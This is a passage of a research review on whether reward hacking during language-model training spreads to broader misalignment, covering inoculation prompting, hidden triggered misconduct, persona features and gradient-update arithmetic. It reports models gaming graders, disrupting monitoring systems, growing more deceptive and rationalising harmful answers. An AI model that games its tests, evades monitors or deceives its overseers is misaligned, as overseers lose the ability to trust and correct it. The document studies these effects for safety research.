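But Qwen 2 was an exception, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training and they still protected it. For Mixtral, a prompt containing an example of a hack elicited no cheating but was still among the more protective prompts. These exceptions don't refute the account, because an instruction could make cheating a thousand times more likely and still produce no cases in a test if cheating was rare enough to begin with. They do show that the observed starting rate doesn't fully predict how well an instruction will work.

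The effect of wording is hard to explain by either permission or surprise. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" worked much worse.

The instruction also doesn't have to excuse the behaviour to reduce misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on three datasets that otherwise caused broad misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. When tested without the sentence, the models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same data without it, but they had still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment.

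Telling a person that cheating is fine gives him an excuse to cheat, but telling him that he is evil doesn't. If both instructions protect a model, their common feature is that they explain the bad behaviour in advance. Inoculation is therefore a poor match for moral disengagement, even though Anthropic's version sounds like a justification.

Those two papers tested only imitation. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) worked with reinforcement learning and used one instruction to generate an answer and another to train on it. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), the model writes its answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under instructions that permit it. Tan and colleagues report that this method reduced the gaming of flawed specifications. They also cite a case study by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing explanatory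 context from the training prompts increased reward hacking even though every label was correct. A model can therefore become more inclined to cheat without being rewarded for it, which a theory based only on practice doesn't predict.

A direct test of the dose explanation would compare an instruction that permits the exploit with one that condemns it, chosen so that the untrained model cheats equally often under both. Training would then increase cheating by about the same amount in each case. If the condemned exploits still led to more misconduct elsewhere, the meaning of the act would matter separately from the size of that increase.

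### Misconduct that waits for a cue

The inoculated models received an instruction in training that was missing from later tests. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that this mismatch can hide what a model has learned. Even an arbitrary sentence that appears in every training prompt can become a cue, so that the model shows a new behaviour only when the sentence is there. When they varied the wording of the inoculation instruction, both useful and bad behaviour carried over to ordinary prompts more often.

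Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to permission may therefore come from changing the prompt, but not all of it can. Anthropic's strict warnings were also training instructions, and they increased misconduct. Wichers and colleagues also tried irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, and these protected much less than instructions to cheat.

If the misconduct is only hidden, the right cue should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction brought it back, and that innocent instructions with a similar form sometimes did too, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so its models may have less hidden misconduct than these experiments suggest, though probably still some.

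Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three newer open models by imitation and measured how much of the behavior returned. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B after training on examples of reward hacking. The inoculated version was also trained on some clean examples.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Gaming the metric, ordinary prompts (0–100) | Misaligned answers when a user types an inoculation instruction or a close variant |
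|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 12.0% |
| Trained without inoculation | 78.4 | 30.4% |
| Trained with inoculation | 16.9 | 14.7% |

Inoculation greatly reduced the hacking itself, and putting the instruction in the prompt led to little more misconduct than the original model would have shown. The same method did worse when the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports. In that case, 32% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt included the instruction. How much misconduct stays hidden evidently depends on the training data.

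To prevent this, Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word that they removed from the model's vocabulary before release. This cut the rate from 32% to 0.1%, but they conclude that the bad behaviour was still in the model, tied to an input that users could no longer type. So permitted exploits still teach the model bad behaviour, and inoculation mainly limits when it appears. Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

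Inoculation may also work less well when training goes on for longer. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments on two of their four kinds of data. They suspect that the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction during training. This could matter a good deal for production runs, which are much longer than most of these experiments.

### Changing the model's opinion of cheating beforehand

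Inoculation has to happen during the same training as the exploit. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could instead learn in advance that reward hacking is harmless. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model began to praise reward hacking, defended it in debate and judged its own exploits more favourably.

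It then learned to hack faster than the original model and became more misaligned. On a combined score from 0 to 1, its four cheating runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five cheating runs without the documents (permutation test, p = 0.008). Part of the gap existed before any cheating, because the documents alone had made the model more likely to disrupt a monitoring system. Permission in the training prompt still reduced misconduct in this model, although one of the instructions worked unreliably.

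This counts against the idea that the model's stated opinion of reward hacking determines what it learns from doing it. The researchers think that pre-training links reward hacking to other misconduct too strongly for their documents to undo. Creating new links was easier. After training on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, the model judged acts that way more often once it had learned to hack. Learning to hack without those documents had no such effect.

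### Repeating the result on other models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's replication, which used openly available models and tasks. The table compares the replication with Anthropic's study and with Jose and Stastny's runs with hints but no documents.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
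|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A pretrained Anthropic model | Two sizes each of Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Tasks | Production coding tasks | Programming-contest problems | 103 coding problems with incorrect tests |
| Wider misconduct after cheating | On every test | Varied between models and runs | Rose along with cheating |
| Effect of permission | 75% to 90% less misconduct | No measurable benefit | Close to models that never cheated |

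The British result contradicts Anthropic's less than it appears to. A reader commenting on the post noted that the instruction "please hack" had produced the most misconduct on average. But misconduct was rare on every test except the one about framing a colleague, and the error bars were wide. Golechha and colleagues agreed that this made it hard to conclude much about inoculation. If a model rarely misbehaves to begin with, an experiment can hardly measure how much permission to hack reduces its misconduct.

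Africa and Holmes cite later work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's study, inoculation wasn't meant to prevent the hacking itself during training. A developer who wants honest code as well as good conduct elsewhere still has to fix the grader.

Warnings hardly changed wider misconduct in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, unlike in Anthropic's model. The first two had already learned to cheat when the warnings appeared, whereas Anthropic's model received warnings from the start. Under the dose explanation, a late warning should matter less if the model ignores it and keeps cheating, because training has little left to change. But cheating dipped temporarily in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, so some change must have occurred.

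### Planted knowledge and selected tasks

Khalifa and colleagues object that experiments which prompt models to hack, or fine-tune them on prepared hacks, may not reflect how misalignment arises in ordinary training. This objection applies to the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who supplied the exploits. Jose and Stastny showed that documents about reward hackers can change what a model learns from cheating, so Anthropic's documents may have affected both how quickly the model learned to hack and what kind of misconduct followed.

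The documents can't be essential, because misconduct also spread in models that were given only hints in the prompt. The hints may matter more, since Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b were given none and stayed mostly well behaved outside coding. Developers can't prevent current models from learning about reward hacking anyway, because it is a common topic in training text.

Anthropic's choice of tasks probably made the effect larger than it would be in normal production training. Only some tasks in an ordinary training mixture have a working exploit, and the rest would reward honest work. The results with recipes and insecure code suggest that diluting the exploits would reduce misconduct more on ordinary questions than in situations that resemble the exploitable tasks.

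The 12% and 75–90% figures come from one developer's models, and the replications show that such numbers depend heavily on the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues also compared whole training runs, not models rewarded for different numbers of exploits, so their results can't show how much any single exploit contributed.

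## Human escalation and gradient updates compared

In a simple case, the gradient update formula shows how much one rewarded exploit changes a model. It also shows how a model in training differs from a person whose lies grow. The difference is clearest when the person gets no feedback.

### How a reward changes the chance of an exploit

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO. After each attempt, the training software changes the parameters, written *θ* (theta), by

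Δ*θ* = *α* × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *π*(response | prompt)

*R* is the score, *b* is a baseline (often the average score on that task), and *α* (alpha) sets the size of the step. *π* is the probability that the model gives this response to this prompt. The last term, ∇ log *π*, points in the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The update makes a response more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

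Suppose a model can only repair the code or edit the test, and that its single parameter is the log-odds of editing the test. It edits the test with probability *p*. A small increase in the log-odds raises log *p* by 1 − *p* times as much, and lowers log(1 − *p*) by *p* times as much. Averaging over the two acts, weighted by how often the model does each, gives

average change in log-odds = *α* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*<sub>exploit</sub> − *R*<sub>honest</sub>)

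The baseline cancels out. The table shows the average change per attempt when *α* is 1 and the exploit always scores 1.

| Current chance of the exploit | Honest work always fails | Honest work passes 60% of the time | Honest work always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 |

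If honest work earns as much reward as the exploit, training doesn't favour the exploit on average. The pressure to cheat therefore comes mainly from tasks that the model can't do or that the grader marks wrongly. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative post on why models keep reward hacking, cites an OpenAI audit of part of a well-known coding benchmark. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. An honest model would often fail such a task, so training on it would favour any exploit that worked.

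The change also shrinks as the exploit becomes certain. At 99% it is a twenty-fifth as large as at 50%, and each further point of log-odds takes about 2.7 times as many attempts as the one before. The original form of GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within each group of attempts. With large groups, this replaces *p*(1 − *p*) with its square root, so the change shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.

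The penny-jar advisers got no feedback after any trial, yet their selfish lies grew. A learner that followed this formula would have stayed the same because it would have had no score to learn from. The analogy might still hold if the advisers supplied their own reward. They knew that high estimates paid more and may have felt pleased with each lie, but the experiment didn't measure any such internal reward.

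### How a minor exploit could make a severe one more likely

A real model has billions of parameters, and many of them affect more than one kind of behaviour. One way to show how learning could spread is to treat the log-odds of an act as a weighted sum of features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something about the situation. One feature might represent the presence of an automatic grader, and another the thought that a rule is only a formality. An update changes the weights of the features that are active at the time.

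Suppose that four equally strong features affect whether a model edits a test, and that training raises each feature's contribution to the log-odds by 2. The log-odds of editing the test rise from −3 to 5, and the probability rises from 4.7% to 99.3%. Suppose also that the model could disable a monitoring system, a severe exploit that training never rewards and that starts at log-odds of −6, or 0.25%. If one of the four weights also affects this exploit, its log-odds rise by 2 to −4, or 1.8%, but if the two acts share no weights, its probability stays at 0.25%.

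In these terms, the practice claim is that exploits share weights with many other kinds of misconduct. The formula doesn't establish this, because it is equally compatible with a model that learns only to edit tests.

How much a shared change matters also depends on where the severe act starts.

| Chance of the severe act before training | Chance after its log-odds rise by 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.8% |
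| 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 11.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 88.1% |

Two models could therefore undergo the same internal change and get very different results on a test of misconduct. If a model's chance of misconduct per attempt rose from 0.25% to 1.8%, a test with 100 attempts would still show no misconduct about 16% of the time. This may be one reason experiments on different models have produced conflicting results about whether reward hacking spreads.

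Sharing also makes the severe exploit easier to learn later, even while the model still rarely uses it. If a later task rewards the exploit, a model that starts out using it 1.8% of the time will try it about seven times as often as one that starts at 0.25%, and training will strengthen it about seven times as fast.

### How permission could redirect the learning

We can add a fifth feature to represent an instruction in every training prompt that says cheating is allowed. An update changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature is active, and the new weight then acts through the same feature, so a feature's share of the learning depends on the square of its strength. If the instruction feature is twice as strong as each of the others, it accounts for four times as much of the learning as each of them does.

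The log-odds of editing the test still rise by 8, but the instruction now accounts for 4 of this and the other features for 1 each. The log-odds of the severe exploit rise only to −5, a probability of 0.67%. Without the instruction, the log-odds of editing a test are 1, a probability of 73%, so the model has still learned much of the rewarded exploit.

Permission to cheat can also reduce the total change by making the model cheat more from the start. If permission raises the initial log-odds from −3 to 1, they need to rise by only 4 to reach 5, and the severe exploit ends at log-odds of −5.5, a probability of 0.41%.

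*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as "explaining away". If you know that the sprinkler has been on, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain. Similarly, if the prompt contains an instruction to hack, a hack in the training data is weaker evidence that the model should hack by default. The paper measures how much the prompt explains the response by comparing the response's log probability with and without the instruction.

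Tan and colleagues showed that an instruction can affect which of two traits a model learns. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often in capitals. In another experiment, they taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it, so an instruction's effect depends on how the model interprets it.

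An instruction used in training may also limit where the learned behaviour appears by moving the model away from its usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model has a default character that influences its behaviour in every context, and local characters that particular prompts bring out. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, under 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

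This could explain why telling a model that it is evil protects it. The instruction brings out a character far from the default, and the bad behaviour becomes attached to it. A strict warning against cheating might do the opposite by keeping the model in its ordinary character while it learns to cheat. Zhao and colleagues' correlations don't test this directly.

### Where people and models match

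The table compares the main processes in the human experiments with their nearest counterparts in a model that learns from rewards.

| | People | A model in training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading aversion | The brain's response to a lie of a given size weakened | Training can weaken features that support refusal | Partial |
| Justification | People whose temptation rose slowly agreed with more excuses | Reasoning that excuses a rewarded act can become more common | Close in form |
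| Habit | Repetition may make a lie automatic | A reward makes the same act more likely in similar situations | Close |
| Self-image | Wanting to seem honest limits how much people cheat | Training can change the model's default character | Partial |
| Choice of act | A person can plan a bigger lie without having tried one | Updates reward only responses that the model has produced | Weak |
| Feedback | Lies grew without feedback | Without a score there is no update | None |
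| Timescale | Dozens of acts in one session | Often thousands of attempts, with updates between batches | Weak |
| Forgetting | Guilt fades with time | Parameters stay the same until further training | None |
| Compensation | Some people do a good deed after a bad one | The formula contains no such process | None |

Human habit has a counterpart in gradient updates almost by definition, because reinforcement makes a rewarded act more likely in similar situations. But a habit of editing tests is only the narrow part of the claim about practice. Justification and self-image matter more, since they could connect one exploit to other kinds of misconduct.

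The closest parallel to human excuses comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short written constitution whose principles included honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the two were about equal.

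In 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution reasoned that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem.

This resembles moral disengagement. But the original model learned to give harmful answers about as often with far fewer excuses, so excuses weren't necessary for learning the behaviour. They may have been a by-product of rewarding a model for breaking rules it had just learned. Researchers could test whether the excuses caused the answers by removing them from the model's reasoning and seeing whether it then refused. Khursheed and colleagues tried a weaker intervention, reminding the model of its constitution, but its refusal rate stayed far below its earlier level.

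The parallel with self-image is less close. In people, the wish to seem honest limits cheating, while the constitution mostly delayed the model's reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues found about the same delay in a model trained without the rule against harm, so the delay didn't depend on the model's commitment to that principle. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a favourable opinion of reward hacking didn't protect the model from wider misalignment.

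Humans and models now differ less in how they choose what to try. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, models used to find exploits by accident, while newer ones often reason about how a grader works and choose an exploit on purpose. A model that can reason about exploits may attempt one it has never tried, as a person can. But training can reward that exploit only after the model attempts it.

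Models also forget differently from people. A model's parameters don't change while it is not in use, but a little further training can change its behaviour quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that training on about 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all of the misconduct on the main test. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after further training.

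A model also can't make up for an earlier reward hack, as a person might for a lie, unless its prompt or memory includes a record of what it did. A new attempt normally starts without that record.

### One conversation and a whole training run

The sellers in the market game could respond to a new pay rule immediately because they read it, much as a model responds to a new prompt. A model's behaviour can change in two ways that are easy to confuse. During a conversation, its parameters are fixed, but everything already in the conversation influences what it writes next. Training changes the parameters, so the effect carries over to conversations that contain no trace of the earlier exploits.

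A model's misconduct can grow without any change to its parameters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in a prompt were enough to cause broad misalignment. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* reports a different route, from Anthropic research in which a model worked for a long time on a task that seemed impossible. As the tests kept failing, internal activity resembling desperation increased, and this activity was linked to attempts to get around the tests. "Desperation" here describes how the activity affects behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

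The penny-jar session resembles a long conversation more than a training run, because an adviser remembered earlier lies, knew the pay rule, received no scores and made all 60 decisions of a block in one sitting. The resemblance isn't exact, since a person's brain changes during the session and some of those changes may last. But the experiment included no later test of whether people had become more dishonest.

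The practice claim is about lasting changes from training, whereas a developer can stop a model from telling larger and larger lies within one conversation by starting a new one. Researchers could test for this kind of escalation by giving one copy of a model all 60 penny-jar trials in a single conversation and giving another copy each trial in a separate conversation. If lies grew only in the single conversation, the growth would come from the record of earlier lies, not from a lasting change. A separate training experiment would have to test whether rewarding those lies made the model more dishonest in new conversations.

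### The case for the analogy

The best argument for the analogy doesn't need models to feel guilt. It starts from the claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, or, in Turner's words, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends, for example, becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that took him to the restaurant, such as the thought that it was nearby. Turner contrasts this account with the assumption, which people often make, that a model trained with rewards will come to want reward.

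When a model is rewarded for editing a test, the update can also strengthen the steps that led to the edit. If the model looked for weaknesses in the grader, it may look for them more often, and if it dismissed the rule against editing tests, it may dismiss other rules more readily too. Similarly, a person who cheats repeatedly may also be practising the thoughts that make cheating possible.

Turner's argument doesn't establish the practice claim, because it leaves open which computations led to the exploit. A model that edits a test because it mistook the test for part of the faulty code may learn only to make that mistake more often. His essay is also mainly about whether agents will value reward itself, and he notes that he hadn't analyzed systems that learn from language before they learn from rewards.

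*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* goes further, suggesting that rewards strengthen desperation even when a model solves a hard task honestly, because the desperation was active during the successful attempt. The update formula gives a reason to doubt this. An update makes a rewarded response more likely in the situation that produced it, so rewarding an honest solution after a desperate search should teach the model to work honestly when it is desperate. If desperation is just as common in failed attempts, the effects on desperation of rewarding some attempts and penalizing others should also largely cancel out.

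The argument is stronger when the desperation appears in the model's written reasoning, because training makes that reasoning more likely along with the rest of the response. The post cites an experiment in which researchers encouraged a model to game coding tests, then removed every answer that had done so. A model trained on the remaining answers still reward hacked far more than usual. The post attributes this to traces of the hacking tendency that remained in the reasoning.

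Some of the internal features that training strengthens are related to character. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They looked for features that became more active when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. They named the one that most strongly controlled misalignment the "toxic persona" feature, because it normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misconduct, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misconduct.

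This feature can also change before a model visibly misbehaves. It became more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It was also more active in GPT-4o trained on reward hacking than in a comparison model, though neither gave misaligned answers on the main test. If small amounts of bad training can shift a model's character before its behaviour changes, early exploits might do damage that ordinary tests miss.

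Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models that they trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features related to manipulation, sarcasm and requests to ignore safety rules became more active, while features related to refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. The weaker refusal features are a model's closest equivalent to a lost inhibition. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from training on the harmful advice.

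These features seem to come from pre-training text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for traits such as evil form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished model. Later training mostly strengthens or weakens them. This helps explain how training on a few narrow examples can affect so much behaviour, since it doesn't have to create a bad character from nothing.

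Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later learning spread further. They trained models on one behaviour without any special prompt, then on a second behaviour under a specific prompt. In every pair they tried, the second behaviour spread more widely than it did without the earlier training. This resembles a slippery slope, because what a model has already learned affects how far the next behaviour spreads. But one of the behaviours was mentioning goblins in every answer, which isn't a transgression, so the effect may come from training in general rather than from practice at breaking rules.

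### The case against it

Dishonesty can escalate because the drive toward it strengthens or because the restraint against it weakens. The behavior looks the same in both cases, so similar escalation in humans and models doesn't show a similar mechanism. The habituation account of human lying attributes escalation to weakening restraint. Rewarding a model for an exploit could either strengthen its tendency to exploit or weaken whatever restrains it.

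To tell a stronger motive from a weaker restraint, researchers would need to test acts that have nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Suppose a severe exploit has a motive worth 2 points and a restraint worth 8, which gives log-odds of −6. Raising the motive to 4 or lowering the restraint to 6 would each give −4, so testing that exploit couldn't distinguish the two changes. Now take another act with the same restraint but a separate motive worth 1. Its log-odds stay at −7 (a probability of 0.09%) if only the first motive has grown, but rise to −5 (0.67%) if the restraint has weakened. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned many exploits but hardly misbehaved elsewhere, so they look more like models with a stronger motive than models with a weaker restraint.

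The research on features doesn't settle the matter either. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, and that a larger change didn't make a feature better at producing misconduct. Only 20% of the features they selected for testing produced misalignment when strengthened. Randomly chosen features did so far less often, so the selected ones do matter, but people chose them partly because their descriptions sounded relevant. Producing misconduct by strengthening a feature also doesn't prove that training produced it in the same way.

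Much of this research also trained models to imitate bad advice rather than rewarding them for exploits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) treats the timing of changes during training as evidence that reward hacking causes a broad shift, not just a narrow gain in skill. But OpenAI's own reward-hacking models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, even though their toxic persona feature was more active. They did become more deceptive, so the shift was real but narrower than the feature's name suggests.

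Models might also resemble people because they learned the pattern from pre-training text, which contains many stories of petty cheats becoming serious criminals. A model could reproduce that pattern without anything in its training that works like fading guilt. The resemblance would then reflect what people believe about escalation, whether or not the belief is true. Jose and Stastny's experiments with documents about reward hackers suggest that text can have this kind of effect.

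The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Lies grew in some experiments and not in others, and researchers disagree on whether fading guilt, excuses or habit explains the growth. Evidence that a model's refusal features weaken would be interesting in itself, but it wouldn't show that the model went through the same process as the penny-jar advisers, because nobody has established what theirs was.

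Finally, developers can intervene in training in ways that have no human equivalent, since nobody can keep an employee's character from changing while he learns which expense claims the company will pay. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to reinforcement learning that discourages changes to a model's default character. Without the penalty, the model reward hacked in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains from training.
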